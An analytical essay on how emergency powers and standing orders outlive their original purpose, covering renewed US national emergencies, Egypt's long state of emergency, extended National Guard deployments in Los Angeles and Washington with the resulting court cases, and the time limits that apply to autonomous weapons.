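The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* counted nearly the same number in force in March 2026. The median age of the 47 emergencies is about eleven years. If the six uncertain ones are also in force, the total is 53 and the median falls to about seven and a half years.

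In fifty years, Congress has never ended an emergency that a president was determined to keep. The only emergency it has ended was the COVID-19 emergency, in April 2023. President Biden opposed the resolution, but he had already announced that he would end the emergency in May, and he signed it.

The annual deadline has had a little more effect. Obama let an emergency over Russian uranium expire in 2013, but he had declared a replacement the year before. Four other emergencies have no renewal on record, including one declared in 2009 over the H1N1 flu pandemic. The pandemic passed, nobody published a renewal notice, and the powers should have ended as Congress intended. An expiry date seems to end emergencies that a president no longer wants or has forgotten.

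An expiry rule has much less effect on emergencies the president wants to keep, because renewal is easy. On March 24, 2026, Trump renewed four emergencies in one day, concerning South Sudan, cyberattacks, Russia and the trade deficit. Presidents have also been declaring emergencies faster. From 1981 until the start of Trump's second term, they declared about seven per four-year term, according to an analysis of Brennan Center data carried by The Spokesman-Review. The Brennan Center's table lists eleven that Trump declared in little more than a year from January 2025.

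### Iran: forty-seven years

On November 4, 1979, Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran and took dozens of hostages. Ten days later Iran's government threatened to withdraw its deposits from American banks. President Jimmy Carter declared an emergency and froze about $12 billion in Iranian assets. He was the first president to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president block property and transactions to deal with an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad.

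The freeze gave Carter something to bargain with. Algeria mediated a settlement dated January 19, 1981, under which the United States released much of the money, and the last 52 hostages flew home the next day. The two governments also agreed to set up a tribunal in The Hague for claims between them.

Carter's successors could have let the emergency lapse in any year, but all of them renewed it. Trump's latest notice, the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), is dated November 3, 2026, and takes the emergency into its 48th year. His one-sentence justification is that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and that the two countries are still carrying out the 1981 agreements. He does not mention the war with Iran that began in February 2026, or the naval blockade that, according to The Business Times' *Trump signals he may resume war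 on Iran in 2027*, the United States restored in July after an agreement collapsed.

Whether Carter's Iran emergency has outlived its purpose depends on how one describes the original reason for it. The hostage crisis that led him to act ended in January 1981, but he declared that the threat came from "the situation in Iran", a phrase broad enough to cover anything from a hostage crisis to a war. Iran and the United States were clearly not at peace in 2026, so the threat is real. But it is a different threat from the one Carter acted on, and nobody had to defend the change in a vote.

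A lapse of the 1979 emergency over Iran might matter less than its age suggests, because most of the later sanctions depend on a second emergency, which President Clinton declared in March 1995. Trump renewed the second emergency too, in a March notice in the Federal Register (2026), and kept the two legally separate. The 1979 emergency mainly covers the remaining frozen property and the measures for carrying out the settlement.

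A possible gap in the 1995 emergency made no visible difference to the sanctions. The Brennan Center says the emergency "technically lapsed for two months in 2018", because Obama had renewed it for one year in January 2017 and Trump did not publish the next notice until March 2018. This is doubtful because the Act counts from the anniversary of the declaration, March 15, and both notices met that deadline.

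### September 14, 2001: the military call-up

Bush's declaration three days after the September 11 attacks bears more directly on the use of force, because it gives the president powers over military personnel. Bush ordered reservists to active duty the same day. The main provision he cited lets a president keep up to one million members of the Ready Reserve on active duty at once without their consent, each for up to 24 consecutive months. Another lets the president suspend some rules on officers' promotion and retirement.

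The 2001 AUMF authorizes the fighting, and the emergency only helps to supply the troops. Because the two are legally separate, repealing the AUMF would leave the call-up powers in place. Without an emergency, a president could still call up reservists under another law, but only 200,000 at a time and for no more than a year.

Presidents have since expanded the powers they use under the emergency. In November 2001, Bush invoked a power to build military facilities without the usual approval from Congress. In October 2017, Trump amended the call-up order so that the Air Force could recall more retired pilots. The Pentagon explained that it was short of pilots, a problem due in large part to airline hiring, so an emergency declared over an attack on New York and Washington was now being used to manage a labor shortage.

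Trump renewed the emergency in September 2026, the 25th renewal in a row, according to Truthout. He said that "the terrorist threat continues", the same words he had used a year earlier in the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Certain Terrorist Attacks* (2025). This is hard to dispute, since some group has probably been planning an attack on Americans in every year, so it can't serve as a test of whether the emergency has ended.

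Elizabeth Goitein, who directs the Brennan Center's work on liberty and national security, objected in 2017 that emergency powers are meant to last only until Congress has time to act, and that Congress had clearly had time since 2001. She seems right. If the armed forces need a larger call-up every year, Congress can write one into permanent law, with whatever limits it chooses. A lasting need is a reason to pass such a law, and it weakens the case for calling the situation an emergency.

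Julie Myers Wood, a Treasury official under Bush, has explained why officials kept renewing a companion emergency of September 23, 2001, under which the government freezes the assets of people it links to terrorism. By her account, quoted by Truthout, nobody ever decided that the arrangement should be permanent, but letting it lapse was unthinkable and reopening it was "problematic". Officials are unlikely to be blamed for renewing an emergency needlessly, but they will be blamed if they let one end and an attack follows.

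### A wall and a tariff

Presidents can also declare a new emergency to use an old power. In the winter of 2018–19, Trump asked Congress for $5.7 billion for a wall on the Mexican border. After a 35-day government shutdown, Congress gave him $1.375 billion. He signed the spending bill on February 15, 2019, and declared an emergency the same day. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, quotes him as saying at the time, "I didn't need to do this". He explained that he wanted to build the wall faster.

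The emergency gave Trump the same power over military construction that Bush had invoked in 2001. The Pentagon moved $3.6 billion from 127 projects on military bases to the border wall. Congress had written that power for projects that troops need in a crisis, such as barracks and airfields. Trump used it for a project that Congress had just refused to fund in full.

Both houses voted to end the emergency, and the numbers show what *Chadha* changed.

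| 2019 | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| First resolution | 245–182 | 59–41 |
| Attempt to override the veto | 248–181, 38 votes short | No vote |
| Second resolution | 236–174 | 54–41 |
| Attempt to override the veto | No vote | 53–36, seven votes short |

Under the 1976 version of the Act, the emergency would have ended in March 2019, four weeks after it began. Instead it lasted until January 2021, when Biden took office and ended it. Trump declared a new one on the first day of his second term.

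In 2025 Trump stretched IEEPA by using it to impose tariffs, which no earlier president had done. The law lets a president "regulate" imports but does not contain the word "tariff." In February he declared emergencies over drugs arriving from Canada, Mexico and China. On April 2 he declared another over the trade deficit, although the United States had run a deficit in goods every year for about half a century. He imposed tariffs under each of them.

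The Senate voted 51 to 48 in April 2025 to end the Canada emergency. A resolution against the trade-deficit emergency failed in a 49 to 49 tie later that month and passed by 51 to 47 in October. The House did not take up these measures that year. The Act gives a committee fifteen calendar days to report a resolution, but in March 2025 the Republican majority had adopted a rule that the remaining days of the session would not count as calendar days for this purpose, so the fifteen days could not run out while the rule was in force. After the rule expired, the House voted 219 to 211 in February 2026 for a resolution against the Canada emergency, about seventy votes short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

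On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Trump issued an order that day ending the tariffs he had imposed under it. But the Court did not decide whether a trade deficit is an emergency. Trump had declared the trade-deficit emergency to impose those tariffs, and on March 24 he renewed it for another year. It remains available for other measures under IEEPA, such as blocking transactions.

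The Court had also stopped Biden from using the COVID-19 emergency to cancel more than $400 billion in student debt. Diamond sees the two rulings as evidence that judges can police emergency powers when a statute sets a standard they can apply. But he says nearly a hundred provisions require only a declaration of emergency. Courts often treat that declaration as a political question they should not judge, so they may have no rule to apply in those cases.

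Diamond's main example is the energy emergency that Trump declared in January 2025 and extended a year later without further explanation. Trump claimed that the country produced too little energy. Agencies then used the declaration to keep coal plants open and shorten environmental reviews, while the administration tried to stop wind farms. A government that really feared a shortage would probably not have blocked that much new capacity, although officials could answer that they wanted steady power, which wind does not provide on a calm day. Diamond wants judges to look harder at the evidence when a president's stated reason seems false, for instance by allowing more discovery of internal documents. He also reports that emergency orders unrelated to IEEPA are on pace to reach six and a half times the average for a presidential term this century. He includes the Washington crime emergency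 of August 2025 in that group.

### Emergencies that keep a government in power

Using emergency powers against political opponents or an election is more dangerous than using them for ordinary policies such as a wall or a tariff. Before the 2026 midterms, activists urged Trump to declare an emergency and take control of the voting. One of them, Peter Ticktin, cited as a precedent the emergency over foreign election interference that Trump declared in 2018 and that presidents have renewed ever since, The Fulcrum reported. The 2018 order concerned sanctions on foreigners, and nothing in IEEPA lets a president run an American election. The midterms took place, and the president's party lost. But the episode shows how someone can present a routine renewal as the basis for something far more drastic.

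Egypt's government used emergency powers against its opponents for three decades. Islamist soldiers killed President Anwar Sadat at a military parade on October 6, 1981, and the acting president declared a state of emergency for one year. An earlier emergency had lasted from the 1967 war until May 1980. Hosni Mubarak became president a week after the assassination and kept the new emergency in place for the rest of his rule.

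Under a 1958 law, the declaration allowed police to detain people without charge, ban gatherings and censor newspapers. Special security courts could try civilians, who could not appeal to a higher court, and the president confirmed or changed the verdicts. During an emergency, he could also send civilians to military courts.

Requiring a separate body to renew emergency powers does not check the leader who holds them if that leader controls the body. Egypt's renewal rule was stricter on paper than that of the United States because parliament had to approve each extension. But Mubarak's National Democratic Party dominated parliament, which approved every extension he asked for, usually for two or three years at a time.

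By the 2000s the government was using the emergency, originally meant for catching Sadat's assassins, to weaken electoral rivals who had nothing to do with his murder. During the 2005 presidential campaign, Mubarak promised to replace the emergency with a law against terrorism. Later that year candidates from the Muslim Brotherhood, a banned Islamist movement that had renounced violence decades earlier, won 88 of parliament's 454 seats and became the largest opposition group. Parliament extended the emergency again in 2006, after bombings in the resort of Dahab. Mubarak then sent 40 Brotherhood leaders and financiers to a military court, which convicted 25 of them in April 2008.

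In May 2010 Egypt's government promised to use its emergency powers only in cases of terrorism and drugs, and 308 members of parliament voted to extend them for two more years. Protesters forced Mubarak out in February 2011. The generals who replaced him did not want to give up the powers, and that September, after a crowd broke into the Israeli embassy, they widened them to cover offenses such as blocking roads and spreading false rumors.

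Egypt's state of emergency ended on May 31, 2012, when the 2010 extension ran out. Egyptians had elected a new parliament in which the Brotherhood's party was the largest, and it did not renew powers that the state had used against parliament's own members. The law had always contained an expiry date, but for thirty years the date had no effect because the president's party decided on renewal. It worked the first time somebody else decided. Egypt's rulers declared another emergency in 2013, and one that began in 2017 lasted until 2021.

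The Fulcrum's *The Quickest Way to Democratic Demise* recounts how Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro declared an economic emergency in 2016, renewed it repeatedly and ruled by decree while he sidelined the legislature.

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney looked beyond these two countries for a general pattern. They studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democratic institutions were 75 percent more likely to decline during a state of emergency than outside one.

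The figure is a relative risk. If 4 in 100 democracies would otherwise start to decline in a given year (a number chosen only for illustration), 7 in 100 would do so under an emergency. This is a large difference, but most democracies that declare an emergency would still not start to decline that year.

Cause and effect are harder to establish. An emergency may help a leader weaken the courts and the press, as in Egypt. But a leader who already plans to weaken them has a good reason to declare an emergency, which is then partly a symptom of that plan. A war or an insurgency could also produce both the emergency and the democratic decline. Statistical controls for conflict and economic trouble can reduce this last problem, but no data set records what a president intends. The study therefore supports treating a state of emergency as a warning sign, but gives weaker support to the claim that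 shorter emergencies would have saved the democracies that declined, since a determined leader might have found another way.

The finding also applies imperfectly to the United States. Goitein points out that in many countries the constitution lets the head of state suspend rights during an emergency. But a declaration under the National Emergencies Act gives the president only powers granted by statute.

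### When an old emergency is not stale

American presidents have a reasonable defense for much of this record. In about 42 of the 47 emergencies in force, a president used IEEPA, mostly to impose sanctions. Congress wrote IEEPA so that a president can't freeze the property of a foreign warlord or arms dealer without declaring an emergency, and can't keep it frozen without renewing the declaration each year. The number of emergencies therefore largely reflects the number of sanctions programs, many of which are still needed for their original reason. For example, George W. Bush declared an emergency in 2008 over North Korea's stock of material for nuclear weapons, and the reason still holds eighteen years later because North Korea has added to the stock.

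Presidents also end sanctions emergencies when circumstances change. Obama ended the one on Burma in 2016, after elections there, and Biden declared a new one in 2021 after a military coup. Trump ended the 2004 emergency on Syria in June 2025, half a year after the fall of Bashar al-Assad, the main target of the sanctions. So presidents don't always renew emergencies automatically, at least in foreign policy, where lifting sanctions can win them something in return. They get nothing comparable for giving up a power to call up reservists.

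The defense is weaker for an emergency like the one Bush declared in May 2003 to protect Iraq's oil revenue from lawsuits while the country rebuilt. Obama ended that protection in 2014 but left the emergency in place, and Trump renewed it in May 2026. Sanctions on members of Saddam Hussein's former government still depend on it, but few people would declare an emergency today to sanction the officials of a government that fell in 2003.

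Presidents can also use an emergency for a new purpose while the original reason for it still holds. Obama declared an emergency over Venezuela in March 2015 and imposed sanctions on officials he held responsible for violence against protesters and other abuses. Maduro's government went on committing such abuses for years, so the original reason still held in March 2025, when Trump used the emergency to threaten tariffs on any country that bought Venezuelan oil.

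## What happened when orders sending US troops into cities were extended?

In 2025 President Trump sent National Guard troops into several American cities under orders that had end dates. He extended the deployments in Los Angeles and Washington more than once. A judge stopped the Los Angeles deployment after six months, but the Washington deployment continues and is now set to end on January 20, 2029.

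The National Guard is made up mostly of part-time soldiers who normally serve under their state's governor. Section 12406 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code lets a president take command of them ("federalize" them) when there is an invasion or rebellion, when there is a danger of either, or when he "is unable with the regular forces to execute the laws of the United States". Section 12407 lets him specify how long they will serve, and when that term ends they return to the governor's command. Washington, D.C., has no governor, so the president commands its Guard at all times.

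### Los Angeles: from 4,000 troops to 300

On June 6, 2025, immigration agents began raids across Los Angeles, and protests followed, some of them unruly. The next day President Trump signed a memorandum that put National Guard troops into federal service for "60 days or at the discretion of the Secretary of Defense". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called up 2,000 members of the California Guard for 60 days, and 2,000 more two days later. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who had not wanted the troops there, sued on June 9.

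The memorandum left open two of the six parts of a grant, the place and the duration. It named neither Los Angeles nor California, and the words after "or" allowed the defense secretary to disregard its time limit.

Judge Charles Breyer described what happened next in his December 10 ruling in *Newsom v. Trump*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Renewed Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). From mid-June through August, Los Angeles had only a few immigration protests, often with a few dozen people, and the city's police handled them without outside help. On July 30 Hegseth ordered the force cut to about 300. In mid-August Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem announced that the immigration operation had succeeded, with 4,481 arrests.

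On August 5, the day before the first 60 days ran out, the Pentagon ordered the remaining 300 troops to serve 90 more days, until November 4. On October 16 Hegseth extended their service again, to February 2, 2026.

### From Los Angeles to Portland

On September 28, after Oregon's governor declined to mobilize her state's Guard, Hegseth called up 200 of its members himself. According to Oregon's complaint, which Breyer cites, Hegseth presented this as a further implementation of the June 7 memorandum, a response to protests in Los Angeles almost four months earlier. Other states had warned Breyer in early June that the memorandum's unlimited scope affected them too.

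Judge Karin Immergut blocked the Oregon call-up on October 4. The next day the administration sent 200 of the 300 Californians to Oregon instead. It also federalized 400 members of the Texas Guard for Portland and other cities. Immergut then barred the deployment of any Guard troops in Oregon. Fourteen more Californians went on to Illinois to train troops there.

In a single October order, Hegseth extended the Californians' service and assigned 200 of them to Oregon. Breyer concluded that the extension was based on events in Oregon, and that sending two thirds of the force away showed it was not urgently needed in Los Angeles.

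The memorandum had no geographic limit, and the troops' purpose, protecting federal staff and buildings, stayed the same when they moved, so the government could reply that this was not carry-over. That is a fair reading of the memorandum, but it fits the statute less well, because trouble enforcing the law in Los Angeles in June does not show that the president was unable to enforce it in Portland in September.

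### Can a judge review an extension?

In June 2025 the administration argued that courts could not review even the first call-up. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed but told judges to be very deferential and uphold a call-up if it reflects a "colorable" (at least arguable) assessment of the facts and the law. JURIST's *US appeals court allows Trump to keep National Guard deployed in California* (2025) reported that the first call-up was probably lawful by that standard.

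California then challenged the August and October orders. The U.S. Department of Justice argued in *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Renewed Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) that no court could review the continuation of a valid call-up. It first pointed to the text of Section 12406, which lets the president "call" the Guard whenever one of the three conditions "is" met. On the department's reading, the conditions apply when the president makes the call, not on every later day. It also argued that Section 12407 lets him decide how long soldiers serve, limited only by the end of each soldier's enlistment.

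The law's history gives this reading some support. In 1903 Congress limited such service to nine months. It removed the limit in 1908 and has not restored it.

The government also pointed to the words "or at the discretion of the Secretary of Defense". It argued that Hegseth had only used discretion that Trump gave him at the start, and that he had not federalized anyone new in California after June. It also said that federalized Guard members are federal soldiers, so a judge who decides when they go home would be interfering in the military chain of command.

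At the hearing, the government's lawyers confirmed that, in their view, courts could never review extensions that followed a valid first call-up. Breyer called this "shocking" and wrote that it would let a president create "a perpetual police force comprised of state troops".

Congress has set no maximum term, and Breyer said the government had the better reading of Section 12407 on that point. But the August order stated that the units "are called into federal service", and the October order used similar language. Breyer therefore treated each as a new call, which had to meet one of the three conditions on the day Hegseth issued it. He asked why the administration kept issuing orders if the June memorandum had been enough by itself. He also found that in 1908 the acting secretary of war had told Congress that troops would serve "until the necessity for their employment no longer exists".

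Breyer's argument seems stronger. On the government's view, the conditions Congress wrote would matter on only one day, so a weekend of rioting could justify a deployment lasting years. The government has a stronger argument about the length of the first order, because nothing in the statute would have stopped Trump from setting a much longer term in June.

The 60-day term therefore mattered, even though the administration could renew it without anyone's approval. Hegseth had to issue a new order to keep the troops, and California could ask a judge to decide whether current facts justified it. Breyer thought a state could also sue over a call-up with no end date once the emergency had passed, but he did not need to decide that because Hegseth had set dates.

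### When calm becomes a reason to stay

The government's second argument, in case Breyer did review the extensions, was that Los Angeles was calmer partly because the Guard was there, and that withdrawing the last troops might bring the unrest back. It cited a clash on July 10 at a cannabis farm in Camarillo, fifty miles from the city, where a crowd threw rocks at federal agents. Its evidence for October was two incidents at a federal building in Los Angeles: a man verbally threatened a federal officer, and a protester damaged another officer's eyes with a laser.

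Breyer answered that a deployment can't justify itself. If unrest is taken as evidence that troops are needed and calm as evidence that they are working, no conditions in the city could justify withdrawing them.

Troops can deter unrest, though, and a commander who withdraws them too early may have to send them back. Breyer had some evidence that the calm had another explanation. Local police had been handling the small protests alone, and on October 18, two days after the second extension, they managed a demonstration of at least 75,000 people with normal resources. He also noted that about 160,000 active-duty service members were stationed in California, which made it hard to argue that the president was unable to enforce the law with "the regular forces".

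### The Supreme Court decides a different question

Breyer barred the administration from deploying the California Guard in Los Angeles and told it to return control of the troops to Newsom. He refused to bar future call-ups based on the same circumstances, because circumstances change and the president is owed deference. California would therefore have to sue again to challenge a new call-up.

On December 12 the Ninth Circuit paused only the part of the lower court's ruling about returning control of the troops, according to its later order in *Newsom v. Trump* (2025). The troops had to leave Los Angeles by December 15 but stayed under federal command.

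On October 4 Trump called up 300 members of the Illinois Guard, mainly for the Chicago area, where the government reported attacks on immigration officers and violent protests at a processing facility. A district judge blocked the call-up. The regional appeals court let the troops remain in federal service but barred their deployment.

In *Trump v. Illinois*, decided on December 23, 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court voted 6 to 3 not to lift the block, as Just Security reported. The Court concluded that "regular forces" probably means the regular military, not civilian officers such as immigration agents. On that reading, a president must be unable to enforce the law with the army before calling up the Guard under this provision. That condition makes sense only where the army could lawfully enforce the law, which the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 forbids unless the Constitution or Congress expressly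 allows it. The government had not identified any such permission for Illinois.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result but worried about how far the Court's reasoning went. He imagined a mob about to storm a federal courthouse in Philadelphia, with the army too far away to arrive in time, and wrote that the president presumably could not use this provision to send the Guard under that reasoning. He also thought the ruling might lead presidents to use the regular military more at home. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, objected that Illinois had given up the argument about "regular forces" in the lower courts and that the Court had revived it on its own.

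The Court expressly declined to say whether judges may review a president's findings under this law, so it did not settle the dispute about extensions. It did cast doubt on the first call-ups, and if a first call-up is unlawful, there is no need to decide whether a second one is lawful.

On December 30 the administration withdrew its request to keep control of the California troops during the appeal, and the next day the Ninth Circuit lifted its pause. Trump announced that he would withdraw the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland, but said troops "will come back" when crime rises, according to Mediaite's *National Guard Troops To Remain In Washington D.C. Through End Of 2026*.

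In the Oregon case, Immergut issued a permanent injunction in November 2025. The government later asked to drop its appeals. OPB's *Trump administration asks court to drop its appeal over Oregon National Guard* (2026) reported that Oregon was willing but wanted the appeals court to tell Immergut to keep monitoring the injunction, because Trump was still threatening to send troops. Chief Judge Murguia (2026) simply dismissed the appeals in an order of February 17.

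In the California case, the government let Breyer's order stand while its appeal was pending, according to Bloomberg Law's *National Guard Troops in LA to Return to Newsom's Control* (2025). An undated case summary, ILRC's *California Sued Trump Over National Guard Deployment to Los Angeles*, lists two appeals as still open. So the clearest ruling that judges can review an extension is a preliminary one by a single trial judge, and a later administration could argue again elsewhere that they cannot.

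### Washington: thirty days for the police, years for the Guard

On August 11, 2025, Trump declared a "crime emergency" in Washington. He required the city's police to serve federal purposes under the Home Rule Act of 1973, which allows this for up to 30 days in an emergency. He also told Hegseth to mobilize the D.C. National Guard, which the 30-day limit did not cover. NPR's *Trump's National Guard deployment in D.C. has been extended until 2029* (2026) recounts that the emergency ended after a month but the troops stayed.

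The Guard mission was originally due to end in November 2025. An October order extended it by three months, to the end of February 2026, and a January order added ten more, to December 31. The Pentagon has since confirmed a third extension of a little over two years, to January 20, 2029, "or until terminated by the President", according to KIRO 7's *National Guard deployment to DC will last through Trump's term*. Trump's term ends that day, so this is the first of the end dates when a different president will be in charge of the decision.

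The D.C. force had over 2,300 troops in early September 2025. In January 2026 it had 2,673, of whom 714 belonged to the D.C. Guard and 1,959 came from eleven states with Republican governors, according to *Trump officials extend National Guard's D.C. mission through 2026* (Lamothe 2026). The number rose to nearly 5,000 in the summer of 2026, when the Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost at more than $3 million a day. By mid-October it had fallen to nearly 3,000.

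Troops mostly patrol in small groups around stations, tourist sights and neighborhoods. They carry guns and have been deputized by the U.S. Marshals Service. They don't make arrests, but they can detain a suspect until the police arrive. They have also shoveled snow and cleaned up parks. In November 2025 a gunman killed one Guard member, Sarah Beckstrom of West Virginia, and wounded another near the White House. The administration sent 500 more troops.

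Trump justifies the mission as a response to crime that he believes the city's leaders had not done enough to fight. The White House reported in April 2026 that the joint task force had made 12,000 arrests and seized thousands of illegal guns. Police and federal agents made those arrests, so the figure does not show what the Guard added. Violent crime was at a 30-year low before the troops came, although accusations that the local police had manipulated their statistics led to an investigation. Two studies, one by the progressive Center for American Progress, found that the Guard had little or no effect on violent crime. Mayor Muriel Bowser credited federal civilian officers, but not the Guard, with helping to reduce crime, and asked Trump to remove the Guard.

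A fall in crime, like the calm in Los Angeles, does not by itself show that the troops caused it. The two studies were at least attempts to estimate what would have happened without the troops.

Elizabeth Goitein told NPR that an emergency announced to last another two and a half years is not an emergency. She said that Trump at best wants to make it normal for soldiers to police Americans, and at worst has a role in mind for them during the transfer of power to the next president. She pointed to the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. The public orders give the troops no role in the transfer of power. Guard members routinely help secure inaugurations, so their presence at the next one would not be unusual. But this force will already be in the capital, armed and under the outgoing president's command, throughout the election and vote count in late 2028 and early 2029.

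### The courts and the Washington deployment

In its *Brief for Appellee the District of Columbia* (2026), the Office of the Attorney General for the District of Columbia argues that no legal provision allows open-ended Guard patrols against ordinary crime. The D.C. militia code, which Congress wrote in 1889 and has hardly changed since, lets the president deploy the Guard against riots and similar violence when the mayor or certain federal officials ask for help. Other laws cover invasions and insurrections.

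The administration first relied on a clause that lets the Guard's commanding general order "drills, inspections, parades, escort, or other duties, as he may deem proper". The city says the clause is about military exercises. On appeal, the administration has relied mainly on a 1964 federal law on pay for Guard members on "training or other duty". The city says that law funds missions authorized by other laws but doesn't authorize any itself. The administration reads both laws more broadly.

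Judge Jia Cobb of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia agreed with the city, and on November 20, 2025, she ordered the Pentagon to stop the deployment (*District of Columbia v. Trump*). But on December 17, three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington unanimously put her order on hold. They thought Trump might win because the president "possesses a unique power" to mobilize the Guard in the federal district. They added that a withdrawal would disrupt the lives of thousands of service members, and that the city had not identified any ongoing injury to its legal interests.

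The same judges were much less comfortable with sending one state's Guard into another state whose governor objects. They called that "constitutionally troubling" (Michigan Public, 2025).

A different panel of the court heard the appeal on October 14, 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Appeals court judges question the government about Trump's DC National Guard deployment* (2026), the judges first asked the government whether a president's power to call up the Guard in Washington has any limits. The troops remain while the case proceeds, and the losing side will very likely appeal to the Supreme Court.

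### Who could refuse an extension?

| | Los Angeles | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| First end date | August 2025 | November 2025 |
| Extended to | November 2025, then February 2026 | February 2026, then December 2026, then January 2029 |
| Largest number of Guard troops | About 4,000 | About 5,000 |
| Condition for using the Guard | Invasion, rebellion, or inability to enforce the law with the regular forces | In dispute |
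| Result | Judge ended the deployment in December 2025 | Troops still there in October 2026 |

In both cities, those who held the power also renewed it. Newsom and Bowser could object to an extension but not refuse it. Congress could have ended either deployment by passing a law, but Trump could have vetoed it, as he did with the resolutions against his border emergency.

State governors had more say over the troop deployment in Washington than the city's mayor did, because they chose whether to send troops. In January 2026, almost three quarters of the force came from their states. If all the governors who had sent troops had declined to renew their deployments, the mission would have shrunk to about 700 soldiers unless the administration found replacements, but most of those governors supported the mission.

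The main difference was that a judge had clearer grounds to review the Los Angeles deployment. Congress had written conditions into the law used there, so Breyer could compare the facts in August and October with the words "is unable". California could also show an injury, because the president had taken control of soldiers its governor normally commands. In Washington, the president already commands the local Guard, and the city is not a state. Judges there are still deciding whether the law contains any condition that a long deployment could fail to meet.

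The 30-day limit on Trump's use of Washington's police was the one deadline he could not extend himself, since only Congress could change it. He let the deadline pass. By then he had more than 2,000 Guard troops in the city under a separate order, so he could keep a federal force on the streets without asking Congress for more time.

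## What changes when a standing order is given to machines?

The Guard members patrolling Washington have a rough idea of why they are there, and they use it to fill gaps in their orders. Armed machines can do that only if someone has designed them to. Before an autonomous force can carry out a standing order, a person has to turn the order into settings, and any part left out of the settings has no effect on what the machines do.

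Suppose a commander wants armed robots to guard a fuel depot in a foreign war. A technician has to specify what counts as a target, for example a person carrying a rifle or a vehicle that drives through the barrier. The technician draws the area's boundary on a map and can also enter a time window. The rules for opening fire might include a spoken warning and a minimum level of certainty that the cameras have identified the object correctly. Someone also has to decide whether robots that lose radio contact should stop, drive home, stay put without firing, or carry on.

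What a weapon is set to do when it loses contact determines whether anyone can still withdraw its order from a distance. Armies have good reason to choose "carry on" because their enemies jam radios. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, pilots chose the final targets on their screens, but the drones could correct their course and finish the attack after losing the signal, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Russia's V2U munition can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator, even where jamming blocks radio control. Jamming won't stop such a weapon, and its own side can't recall it while contact is down.

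### A ship's gun in automatic mode

Since 1980, the US Navy has used the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles close to a ship. In automatic mode, the gun searches the sky, tracks an approaching object and fires without a further human decision, because a crew could hardly react in the few seconds available. Its computer checks whether the object is getting closer, whether its speed is within set limits, and whether it could still turn and hit the ship, but it does not distinguish friend from enemy.

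| Part of the grant | What the gun's settings contain |
|---|---|
| Who may act | Nothing about rank or office; whoever works the controls can switch the mode on |
| Against whom | Speed, course and distance, as a stand-in for "enemy missile" |
| Where | A zone around the ship, which moves with the ship |
| For what purpose | Nothing |
| Until when | No date; the mode stays on until someone changes it |
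| Who may renew or revoke | Nobody needs to renew it; whoever works the controls can switch it off |

The captain's orders and the navy's rules fill several of these gaps, but they bind only the crew. With the same settings, the gun would fire at the same objects during a war, a year after the peace treaty, or after a mutiny. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released a cloud of chaff, material meant to mislead enemy radar. A Phalanx in automatic mode on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at the chaff because it matched the gun's settings, although shooting at it protected nobody. A few rounds struck the Missouri.

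The missing purpose causes little trouble when the target class is as narrow as "fast object about to hit this ship", since few things besides missiles fit it. The depot robots' target class, "person carrying a rifle inside the boundary", is much wider. It covers the raiders the commander had in mind, but also a local police officer, a hunter who wanders in after the cease-fire, or a soldier the lawful government has sent to retake the depot. A human guard would use the purpose of the order to tell these people apart.

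### From one target to a class of targets

The Pentagon's main policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, classifies them by who selects the target. Its 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, allows a semi-autonomous weapon to engage only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

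An operator who picks a target for a semi-autonomous weapon gives a discrete authorization, much like the person who releases the code for a nuclear weapon. Switching on an autonomous weapon is closer to giving a standing authorization. The user may not know exactly which target the weapon will strike, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

The distinction can break down within minutes. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation scouts detected twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive leaves unclear whether the drones may now hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The group the commander approved no longer exists, so the authorization is arguably out of date after less than half an hour. A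 swarm that keeps searching would in effect be attacking a class of targets that nobody had approved.

Weapons are often semi-autonomous only because policy requires it. Anduril, an American defense company, makes Altius drones that can reportedly carry out a whole mission on their own, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. A military that dropped this step would replace separate approvals with a standing authorization, without building a new weapon.

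Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the United States does not currently authorize offensive, fully autonomous weapons, though the Pentagon has not directly confirmed this. But officials are preparing for a change. In April 2026 they approved a revised targeting doctrine that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

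### What the American time limit covers

The 2023 directive requires testing to give confidence that a weapon will complete engagements within a time frame and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. The directive sets no limit in minutes or miles, which is reasonable because a gun that fires for seconds and a drone that circles for hours need different limits.

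But a limit on each engagement does not limit how long the order stays in force. Suppose the depot robots must finish every engagement within two minutes and within 300 yards of the fence. If they open fire twice a week, they will have completed 1,040 engagements after ten years. Every one could satisfy the rule, even though the war may be over and the commander who gave the order may have retired. To prevent this, the order itself would need an end date, which the directive does not require.

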